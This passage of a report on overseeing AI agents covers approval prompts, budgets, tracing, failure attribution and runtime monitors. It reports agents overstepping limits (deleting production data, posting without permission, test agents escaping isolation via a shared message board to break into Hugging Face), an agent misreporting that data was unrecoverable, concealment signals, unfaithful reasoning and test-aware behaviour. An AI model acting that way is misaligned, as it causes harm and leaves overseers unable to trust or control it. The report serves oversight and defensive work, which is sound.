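The last screen stated, for example, that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. With only 20 people per screen, its true advantage over the full log could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen. Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence at all.

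People can also approve a plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single step. They may be reading plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so a major departure from it should need new approval.

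Huang also discusses approving outcomes. Google DeepMind has proposed that people delegate a task to an agent only if a program can verify the result. This suits a coding task with good tests, but it is much harder to write a test for a well-organised inbox. Huang concludes that an instruction with no specified outcome is closer to a general permission to act than to a task.

A system can enforce caps and budgets without judging what each action means. A cap limits the total effect of one kind of action. If the email agent normally bins 30 newsletters a day, a daily cap of 50 would barely affect its work but would stop it from emptying an inbox of 10,000 messages.

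A budget limits the money, time or number of actions a whole task can use. *Claude Code as an Autonomous Agent*, a tutorial, describes settings that cap an agent's turns and spending. A $50 budget would have stopped the agent that spent $4,200 in three hours of retries after about two minutes, even with nobody watching. An agent taking two actions a second would use up a budget of 500 actions in just over four minutes. Sub-agents must draw on the same budget, or an agent could multiply its allowance by creating more of them.

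Neither limit helps when the first action does all the damage, as at PocketOS. A budget therefore works best alongside the four classes, which cover single dangerous actions while the budget covers the accumulation of small ones. A budget will also cut off some long tasks that are going well.

### The cost of asking too often

*Aegis OS* (2026) models the delay when a coding agent must ask permission before every change. Over 50 scripted tasks with 1,500 tool calls, the agent made 860 requests and never took more than four steps without asking. At an assumed five seconds per answer, people would spend 71.7 minutes responding, while the software itself ran for less than half a second. Five seconds is optimistic; at the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their simplest screen, the total would be nearly four hours.

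Frequent approval requests also prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is weak evidence that auto mode causes the increase, because heavy users may be more likely to adopt it.

Too many permission requests can also leave an agent with more autonomy than anyone intended, because users turn the requests off. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the requests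 didn't make clear how the files would be affected.

Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Anthropic supports this claim with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks of nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is far too low to let an agent send someone's email unasked.

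The case for more autonomy is stronger for actions that people can undo. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports from the same Anthropic study that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. If that rate held for the 1,500 tool calls in *Aegis OS*, gating only the irreversible ones would produce about 12 approval requests instead of 860. Some reversible actions are harmful enough to need a gate too, which might raise the total to several dozen, but a person could read that many far more carefully than 860.

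## Recording an agent's actions and tracing a failure to its cause

A person can review an action carefully and still be wrong about the facts behind it. In OWASP's false-alert example, someone might approve the order to isolate a healthy server, and the company might discover the mistake only when users complain. To find the cause, an engineer has to work backwards through what each agent read, concluded and did, which is possible only if the system recorded those things at the time.

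### What observability means

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the term "observability" around 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. In his sense, a system is observable if someone who sees only its outputs for a limited time can work out its internal state.

Take a train that starts at position x and moves at a constant speed v. Its state is these two numbers. If an instrument reports the train's position every second, the first two readings are

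y₁ = x and y₂ = x + v

and anyone can solve these for x and v. If the instrument reports only speed, the readings are y₁ = v and y₂ = v. The second equation repeats the first, so no number of readings will reveal where the train is. More generally, a system whose state consists of n numbers and changes by a fixed linear rule is observable if n readings in a row give n independent equations.

Kalman's test doesn't apply directly to a language model, whose state is enormous and changes in ways that are far from linear. Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, to mean how well someone can work out a system's internal state and reasons from what it records. As in the train example, more data of the wrong kind still doesn't help. A log of actions and times can be very long and not show why an agent raised an alert.

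Logging means writing records, and monitoring means watching for conditions that someone chose in advance, such as a rising error rate. A system is observable if people can also use its records to answer questions that nobody thought of beforehand.

### A trace of a failed task

A trace is the linked record of all the steps in one task, and a span is one timed step in it. Suppose a supplier's overnight backup triples the traffic to a company's payment server, pay-2. A detection agent takes this for an attack, a defence agent isolates the server, and customers can't pay. The trace might look like this:

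| Span | Parent | Operation | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Run orchestrator, version 12 | "Watch traffic and contain attacks" | pay-2 isolated |
| 2 | 1 | Run detection agent, version 7 | Traffic to pay-2 has tripled | Alert: attack on pay-2 |
| 3 | 2 | Call model, May release | Traffic figures | Request to look up the sender |
| 4 | 2 | Run tool "find owner" | The sender's network address | Timed out after 30 seconds; text returned to the model: an empty list |
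| 5 | 2 | Call model, May release | Traffic figures and the empty list | "No known owner, so this is an attack" |
| 6 | 1 | Run defence agent, version 4 | The alert | pay-2 isolated |
| 7 | 6 | Call model, May release | The alert | Request to isolate pay-2 |
| 8 | 6 | Ask for approval | "Isolate pay-2: attack in progress" | Night engineer approved after 9 seconds |
| 9 | 6 | Run tool "isolate server" under the defence agent's account | Server: pay-2 | Succeeded |

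The parent column gives the span that started each step. Reading upwards from the damage, we see that span 9 carried out what the defence agent asked for. In span 8 a person approved the action, but the request didn't mention the lookup. Span 7 follows from the alert, which was based on the conclusion in span 5 that the sender had no known owner. That conclusion was based on a lookup that never finished.

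In span 4, the program around the tool turned a timeout into an empty list, so the model had no sign that anything had gone wrong. The company should fix that program. If the text returned to the model had mentioned the timeout, the fault would be the model's reasoning in span 5, and the company might need to change the model or its instructions instead.

Without the trace, the timeout, the alert and the shutdown would probably be in three separate logs. Timeouts are common, so an engineer would have little reason to connect this one with an outage.

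### How a trace ID travels

The spans in a trace usually come from several programs, which may run on different machines. They can be joined because each one carries the same trace ID:

1. The program that starts the task generates a long random number as the trace ID.
2. When it calls another agent or tool, it sends the trace ID and the ID of its current span along with the request. On the web, programs usually put both in a header called "traceparent", which a standard named Trace Context defines.
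3. The receiving program creates a new span, records the span ID it received as the parent, and passes on the trace ID with its own span ID in any further calls.
4. Each program sends its finished spans to a central store, which groups them by trace ID and rebuilds the tree from the parent links.

If one tool ignores the header, its spans start a new trace, and the engineer has to match the two traces by time or content. There are now conventions for carrying this context across the Model Context Protocol, with spans on both the agent's side and the tool's, but they help only where both sides implement them (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

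A parent link shows which step started another, but not what information the new step used. The defence agent's parent is the orchestrator, but its decision depended on the detection agent's conclusion. In a trace of nine spans, a reader can see this dependence from the text of the alert. It is much harder to see when an agent saves a false conclusion to memory and another session reads it three days later. The new session has its own trace ID and no parent link to the earlier one, so the saved conclusion needs a record of where it came from.

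### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for traces. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields, so that "model" or "agent ID" means the same thing in records from different companies. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the fields for agents have different levels of requirement:

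| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; model provider |
| Required when available or applicable | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID; requested model; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that actually answered; number of tokens |
| Opt-in | Standing instructions; messages sent to the model |

The opt-in fields contain much of what the engineer needed in the pay-2 case. With the default settings, the trace would still show that the lookup had failed, but it would omit the empty list in the model's input. Without that list, the engineer would have no evidence that the model's input did not mention the timeout.

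It is also worth recording which model answered, although the specification only recommends this field. In the specification's example, a program requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" answers. If a provider updates a model without changing the name that programs request, a trace without this field can't help an engineer decide whether the update caused a new kind of error.

These conventions are still changing. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, labelled them as in development, and had not officially released a version from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also says existing software should keep its older field names by default, so two programs in one company can follow the conventions and still name the same thing differently. Wang advises pinning the version in use and testing it. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells software for routing and recording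 model calls, but the advice would make sense for any unfinished standard.

### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* calls for agents that people can inspect, trace and control while they run. It became part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project in September 2026. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

*Agent Control Standard* (draft version 0.1.0) puts a separate program called a Guardian Agent beside the working agent. At set points, called hooks, the agent's software sends the guardian a description of what is about to happen or has just happened. The guardian can allow the step, deny it, modify it, ask for approval or defer the decision. The standard defines 16 hooks, including ones for tool calls, memory and sub-agents, but a basic system needs only six.

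Two of the optional hooks run when the software shortens an agent's context, one before and one after. They could preserve evidence that a summary leaves out, such as a timeout message.

The rest of the standard comes in profiles, which a product can adopt separately:

| Profile | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Core (mandatory) | The basic hooks, the guardian's five responses and a chained record of the session |
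| Trace | A standard record of every supported step, including the guardian's decisions |
| Inspect | A list of the models, tools and memory stores in use, with an optional extension for changes during a session |
| Provenance | The origin of each piece of data and, where applicable, what it derives from |
| Crypto | Digital signatures |
| Audit | A fingerprint of the content of every request |

A product can therefore conform to the standard without producing OpenTelemetry traces or recording where its data came from. A company that wants strong observability should ask suppliers which profiles they support. The provenance profile is the most useful for tracing false information through an agent's memory, because it can link a saved note to the lookup it came from.

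The standard is at an early stage. The roadmap in the project's introduction, also titled *Agent Control Standard*, limits version 0.1 to documentation, definitions and requirements. Version 1 is meant to add a sample guardian and software that converts the standard's records to OpenTelemetry's format.

### Protecting the records

An agent that can edit its own logs can destroy the evidence of its mistakes, even by accident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe an update agent with broad write access to a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. An agent short of disk space could also delete old logs without being asked. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

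The program around the agent should therefore write the records. In the pay-2 trace, the program that ran "isolate server" would record that the action succeeded. The agent's own report is weaker evidence. At Replit, for example, the agent falsely told its user that the lost data was unrecoverable. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

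A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by record i)

Changing record 4 changes h₄, and therefore h₅ and every later fingerprint. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so another system should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Checking the chain also can't detect a record that was false when the program wrote it, or a step the program never recorded.

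The Agent Control Standard's mandatory profile requires the chain to cover only details about each step, such as its type. The standard recommends including a fingerprint of the request itself, and requires it once a product adopts the Audit profile. Without the fingerprint, someone could change the server named in a recorded request and leave the chain intact.

Accurate logs can also mislead readers about who was responsible. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's authority to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did make those payments. To avoid this, a trace should record whose request led to each action as well as whose account carried it out.

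### Gaps, volume and privacy

A trace covers only the steps that some program records. The agencies warn that tools may operate outside the part of a system that is monitored. Many companies collect traces at a gateway, a program that all calls to models and tools are supposed to pass through. Wang points out that a gateway can't record planning or tool use inside the agent's own software, or calls that bypass the gateway. If a coding agent runs a script that deletes a disk through a hosting company's API, the gateway may record nothing. The agent's software should record the command, and the hosting company's log should show the deletion. An engineer may need both records to connect the command to the deletion.

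Recording everything quickly becomes expensive. At each step, an agent's software sends the model the whole history so far. If each of n steps adds k tokens, saving the full input every time takes

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 5.05 million tokens, about 50 times the 100,000 that the steps actually added. Storing each piece of text once and having later spans refer to it avoids most of this. It must still be possible to rebuild exactly what the model saw, especially after the software has shortened the history.

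Many systems save space by keeping only a sample of traces. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that network engineers have long logged one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate works for estimating averages but not for explaining a particular failure, because the chance that its trace was kept is 0.1%. Deciding at the start of a task whether to keep its trace doesn't help either. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for this decision, such as the requested model and the server's address, give little indication of whether the task will fail. Holding every trace until the task ends and then keeping the failures works better, but some failures, such as a wrong refund, come to light only weeks later.

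Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping more detailed records where mistakes would be more serious. An agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications needs fuller records than one that summarises meetings. Their example of a bank also shows the limits of what one company can do, since the records of an agent's work may be spread across several organisations that don't share them.

The same records create a privacy risk, because prompts and tool results often contain personal or confidential data. A company can remove sensitive fields before storing a trace, restrict who can read it, and delete it after a set time. Some products can leave out the text and keep only the structure, model names and timings. The trace would then show that the detection agent called the model twice and a lookup timed out, but not what the model concluded.

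Logs can also store fingerprints of text instead of the text itself, as proposed in a draft logging format for agents published through the IETF, an internet standards body. An engineer can use a fingerprint to confirm that a document they already have is the one the agent used, but can't recover the document from it. Fingerprints don't fully protect short or predictable values, because anyone could, for example, calculate the fingerprint of every possible four-digit code and see which one matches.

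### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before acting. A trace can record this text, but it may not be the real reason for the action. The *Agent Observability Standard*, an earlier OWASP project, includes a "thought" field in its sample traces. In one sample, the thought is that the agent needs to search for recent papers on AI safety, and the next action is a web search.

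But a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what caused its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where adding the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the result shows that written reasoning can't be assumed to be a complete record of causes.

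An agent's written reasoning still helps to find its errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three models to find the faulty step in 311 runs of a text-game agent. Removing the agent's reasoning from the records reduced their accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points.

In the pay-2 case, the model wrote that the traffic was an attack because the sender had no known owner. An engineer can test whether the missing owner caused the alert by repeating span 5 several times with the owner's name in place of the empty list. If the model still reports an attack, something else in its input was probably enough to cause the alert. This test gives better evidence than asking the agent afterwards, as the founder of PocketOS did.

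### Why failures appear far from their cause

A failure often becomes visible some steps after it began, because later steps can be correct in themselves while using a false input. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents planning a trip. At step 73, the lodging agent begins recording nightly prices as if they covered both nights. The planning agents reuse the figure, and it passes later checks. One check corrects a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but leaves the lodging total unchanged. Someone working back from the final budget would find that correction first and might think the arithmetic was now right.

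Repetition also hides where an error began. If agent B makes a false claim and agent C repeats it, both steps contain the same error, and C's may be closer to the visible damage. Checking the final answer can't show which step introduced the error because, as Yu and colleagues point out, very different histories of adopting and correcting errors can end in the same wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about which step counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that nobody repairs before the end. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out, the instruction is the cause. Other researchers label the point at which failure becomes inevitable, or the first visible sign of trouble. In the pay-2 trace, the earliest decisive error is span 4, where the timeout became an empty list. Failure became practically inevitable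 at span 8, when the engineer approved the isolation. The first visible sign may have come after the trace ended, when customers couldn't pay. All three are worth finding. Span 4 shows what to repair, and span 8 shows where a better approval screen might have prevented the damage.

### How well people and models find the faulty step

Failure attribution means finding the source of a failure in a trace. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often the chosen step exactly matches the labelled one, and agent accuracy is how often the chosen agent is the right one. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent may act dozens of times in a run.

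Models did poorly on the first benchmarks for tracing agent failures, which appeared in 2025. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with human labels for the responsible agent and step. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark's automatically generated teams, GPT-4.1 found the exact step 29.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 31.3%, even with the correct answer to the task. TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find and classify every error in 148 long traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

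By late 2026, the highest scores were far better, but mainly on artificial errors:

| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Researchers planted them | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Ordinary failures | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| LongRCA, all 1,140 runs | Ordinary failures | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, 200-run subset | Ordinary failures | RCTA with Kimi K3 | 31.5% |

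Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators started from successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept only the runs that the error caused to fail (*ReCast*, 2026). The labels are reliable because the researchers know exactly where each error entered.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns from labelled failures to rank the faulty step in a trace above the others, representing each step by its words and word fragments. It found the exact step in 90.9% of Who&When Pro's 6,257 text runs. The same approach found the exact step in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's 218 ordinary failures, though this was still better than the two other trained methods.

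The artificial errors were probably easier to find because planting them left traces in the wording. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that read each step by itself, so it couldn't compare a claim with what had happened earlier. It still found the faulty step in every run of one agent system in Who&When Pro and in 95% of runs of another. These two systems account for 57% of the benchmark's text runs. RecordRoute also uses the words in each step, so its high score may depend heavily on the same traces.

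In the text-game system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs found at least 99.7% of the errors, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, found 56% to 59%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. So a company that chose a debugging tool by its score on the original runs might pick one that had learned little about debugging.

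On a different benchmark that mixes planted errors with ordinary ones, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each scored 50.3%. The classifier scored 66% on planted errors and 20% on ordinary ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48% and 55%. Scores on ordinary errors are the better guide to debugging a real system.

LongRCA is the hardest of these tests and probably the closest to long agent tasks. Its runs average 156 steps, and the median run continues for 48 steps after the original error. Zhang and colleagues' method, RCTA, summarises sections of the trace to find suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text. It adds the instructions the agents received, where the trace contains them, and asks a model whether the error was already there. RCTA found the exact step 24.1% of the time on the full benchmark, compared with 13.2% for the best existing method they tested. Counting answers within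 five steps either way raised its score to only 37.4%.

RCTA did better at naming the responsible agent, scoring 51.1%, but always blaming the role most often at fault in that kind of task would have scored 40.3%. Comparing the 31.5% on the smaller subset with the original model's 24.1% on the full benchmark overstates the improvement from using a different model. The subset gives equal weight to five kinds of task, whereas travel planning, the hardest for RCTA, makes up 60% of the full benchmark. With equal weights, the original model's score on the full benchmark would be 28.3%.

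People find this difficult too. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students label the runs. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. If each run has one right answer and two students never make the same mistake, 40.3% agreement would mean that each student was right about 63% of the time. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs, including some that remained ambiguous.

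Agreement is much higher on short, structured tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 486 failed runs. On τ²-Bench runs, which involve conversations with users and average 29 steps, agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, it fell to 0.67. Some disagreement is unavoidable because many failed runs have no single decisive mistake.

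With accuracy this low, engineers should treat an automated answer as a lead to check. They can restart the task from just before the suspected step, correct that step, and see whether the failure disappears. For pay-2, this means making the lookup report its timeout and running the agents on a copy of the network, where isolating a server does no harm. Models can act differently on identical input, so engineers should run both the original and the corrected version several times. The comparison also requires the same model version, instructions and tool results as on the night of the outage, which must come from the trace.

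## Detecting errors while an agent is running

Tracing the pay-2 outage to a faulty lookup may prevent the next outage, but it comes too late to help the customers who couldn't pay. A monitor is a program, model or person that checks an agent's behaviour and raises an alert or blocks an action. To be useful, it has to detect a mistake before most of the damage is done, without raising so many false alarms that people stop reading them.

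### What each kind of monitor sees

| Kind of monitor | What it examines | What it might notice in the pay-2 case | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Actions, compared with conditions that somebody wrote in advance | An agent is isolating a server that handles payments | Anything nobody thought of |
| Statistical baseline | Counts, rates and times, compared with past behaviour | This agent has never isolated a payment server before | Errors that look like normal work |
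| Second model | The agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning | The alert relies on an empty search result | Mistakes that the second model would make too |
| Readings of internal activity | Numbers inside the model as it works | Signs of doubt that the alert leaves out | Patterns that researchers can't yet interpret |

Fixed rules are fast, take little compute, and are easy to test. One useful kind is a tripwire, such as a fake password that no legitimate task needs. Any use of the password is suspicious, so the rule produces almost no false alarms. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems.

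A baseline needs no list of bad actions. One common method is to calculate

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is today's figure, μ (mu) is the usual average, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure normally varies. Suppose a defence agent isolates four machines a day on average, with a standard deviation of two. A monitor that raises an alert when z exceeds 3 will do so at the eleventh machine. That would catch a runaway sweep of the network, but not the pay-2 error, where a single isolation did all the damage.

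An error that is present from the start becomes part of the baseline, so it looks normal. The refund agent that misread its shop's returns policy overpaid by about $900 a day from the first day, so its payments would never have departed from their average. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that detectors tuned to normal behaviour can also miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. Some unusual events are harmless, such as the backup that tripled the traffic to pay-2.

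A second model can monitor the agent and judge what its actions mean in context. Some monitors, such as the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, read only the agent's actions. Others, including OpenAI's, also read the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. This reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it may leave out the real cause of an action.

Reading a model's reasoning is less informative if training has taught the model to hide it. That could happen if developers reward reasoning that looks good. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it tries hard to avoid this but found that some training runs had done it by accident.

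Errors can also be detected by reading a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. To produce each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in them. In April 2026, according to TechRadar, Anthropic found internal signals linked to "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" in Claude Mythos Preview that did not always show in its responses. Companies that use a model over the internet normally can't run probes because they lack access to its internals. A probe for concealment would also be little use for catching sincere mistakes, such as an agent treating a false alert as real, because the agent isn't concealing anything.

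### From an event to a decision

In the pay-2 case, a check before the action might have gone like this:

1. The defence agent proposes to isolate pay-2. The program that runs its tools holds the call.
2. The program sends the monitor the proposed call, the steps that led to it and the agent's instructions.
3. The monitor estimates a 70% chance that the action is a mistake. The company has set the threshold for payment servers at 20%.
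4. The program blocks the call and pages the engineer on duty, with a note that the owner lookup timed out.
5. The engineer repeats the lookup, finds that the traffic comes from a supplier and cancels the isolation.

Anthropic now uses a similar check in its cybersecurity tests. A classifier, a model that sorts what it reads into categories, looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it flags one, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

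Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but blocks more legitimate work. Blocking also slows the agent down, because each action has to wait for its check. At two seconds per check, 300 actions take ten minutes longer.

A monitor that only raises an alert doesn't slow the agent, but it doesn't stop the action either. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so an alert would have been useless. For the refund agent, an alert on the first evening would have prevented nearly all the losses. Blocking is therefore better for actions that nobody can undo, while alerts can be enough where harm builds up slowly.

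A company can also review a sample of transcripts after the work is finished. If it checks a fraction s of them and recognises a fraction d of the mistakes in those it checks, it catches any one bad run with probability s × d. With a 5% sample and 90% detection, that probability is 4.5%. If the same mistake occurs in four separate runs, the chance of catching at least one is only 17%.

### Why most alerts are false

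Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which ten are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 10,000 harmless actions, so only about one alert in 1,100 is correct.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of actions that are harmful), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Better detection barely helps when b is this small. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still be wrong in 99.9% of its alerts. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

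| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

At one minute each, the alerts in the top row would take a person 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Someone who has just dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. If reviewers recognise only half of the real alerts, the monitor's 90% detection rate falls to 45% in practice. At Anthropic, monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

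A rate of ten harmful actions in a million is realistic. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 100 of every million responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than two. The true rates could be higher, since these figures include only what the monitoring caught.

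Serious incidents can be far rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which a model under test had reached the open internet. A search of that size with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag about 48,000 harmless transcripts.

### Checking in stages and by impact

A company can reduce false alarms by running a quick check on everything and a more careful one on whatever the quick check flags. Suppose the quick check is the monitor in the example, which raises nine true alerts and 10,000 false ones, and the careful check confirms 95% of the true alerts and clears 99% of the false ones. That leaves eight or nine true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly one in 13 is real.

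This calculation assumes that the careful check can easily clear the false alerts. If both checks use similar models, they may misjudge the same harmless actions. The careful check also never receives the bad actions that the first check missed, and it misses some of those it does receive, as the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode did.

The computing cost of two stages is

cost of the cheap check + share flagged × cost of the careful check

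Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach in its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations, and cut their computing overhead from 23% to about 1%. For example, if the careful check would add 23% when run on all traffic, and the lightweight check adds 0.8% and flags 1% of traffic, the formula gives a total of 0.8% + (1% × 23%), or about 1%.

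The first check can be more sensitive because the careful check reviews what it flags. If the first check caught 99% of harmful actions and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the two stages together would catch 9.4 of the ten harmful actions, but they would also raise 1,000 false alarms and increase the overhead to about 3%. Monitoring agents may add more overhead than this, because a monitor often needs a long history to recognise a mistake.

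The company could also concentrate on the actions that could do the most harm. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or 8,000 in a million. If five of the ten harmful actions are among them, running the original monitor on only those 8,000 would give four or five true alerts and 80 false ones. The company could then use slower, cheaper checks for the other actions.

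People can also consider impact when deciding which alerts to read first. An alert with a 1% chance of being real and $50,000 at stake has an expected loss of $500. One with a 50% chance and $20 at stake has an expected loss of $10, so it can wait, even though it is far more likely to be real.

Srikumar and Nguyen would base both the level of monitoring and the detail of the records on the risk of each deployment. They say that engineering budgets usually determine the level of monitoring now. Their approach depends on someone judging the risk correctly in advance, which is difficult when an agent's task looks trivial.

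### Published results and the problem of scale

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of real cases of overreach and blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If the same rates applied to a million actions, ten of them harmful, the reviewer would catch about eight of the harmful actions and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones.

Tests on past incidents have produced more impressive results. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic tested its new detection tools on the cases in its October 2026 report, and the tools blocked every case. In preliminary tests on recordings of the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its own reviewer of risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

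These results are probably optimistic, because both companies already knew what had gone wrong. A test made up entirely of incidents also can't measure false alarms. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes a more demanding series of OpenAI tests in October 2026, which included simulated agents trying to evade or disable the monitors. Monitoring results are harder to interpret when models suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

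Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that no mature system exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity with which companies now use them. Regulators and safety experts assume that such a system exists. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring agents' reasoning before they act. Meanwhile, the share of agents' tools that can directly edit files, run code or make payments rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

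Cheaper classifiers solve only part of this problem, because someone still has to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewing an agent's decisions can also take more expertise. If a bank's agent flags a new client, the reviewer may have to decide whether the flag was a defensible judgment or discrimination.

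Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor agents as well as restrict them, because restrictions only work against failures that someone has predicted, and monitoring is meant to catch the rest. Their article appeared on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. The company had not yet identified the attackers as OpenAI's agents.

### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee who followed its advice exposed large amounts of sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Meta said the data did not leak outside the company (Knowles, 2026,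 *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*).

A monitor that checked only the agent's actions would have found just a forum post. The employee took the dangerous step, so a monitor that flagged people suddenly gaining access to the data would have been more likely to catch the problem.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, but they were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

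OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note for others on a shared software service | – |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
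| 4–5 July | Heavy activity made the service fail | OpenAI found the compromise and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents regained internet access | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
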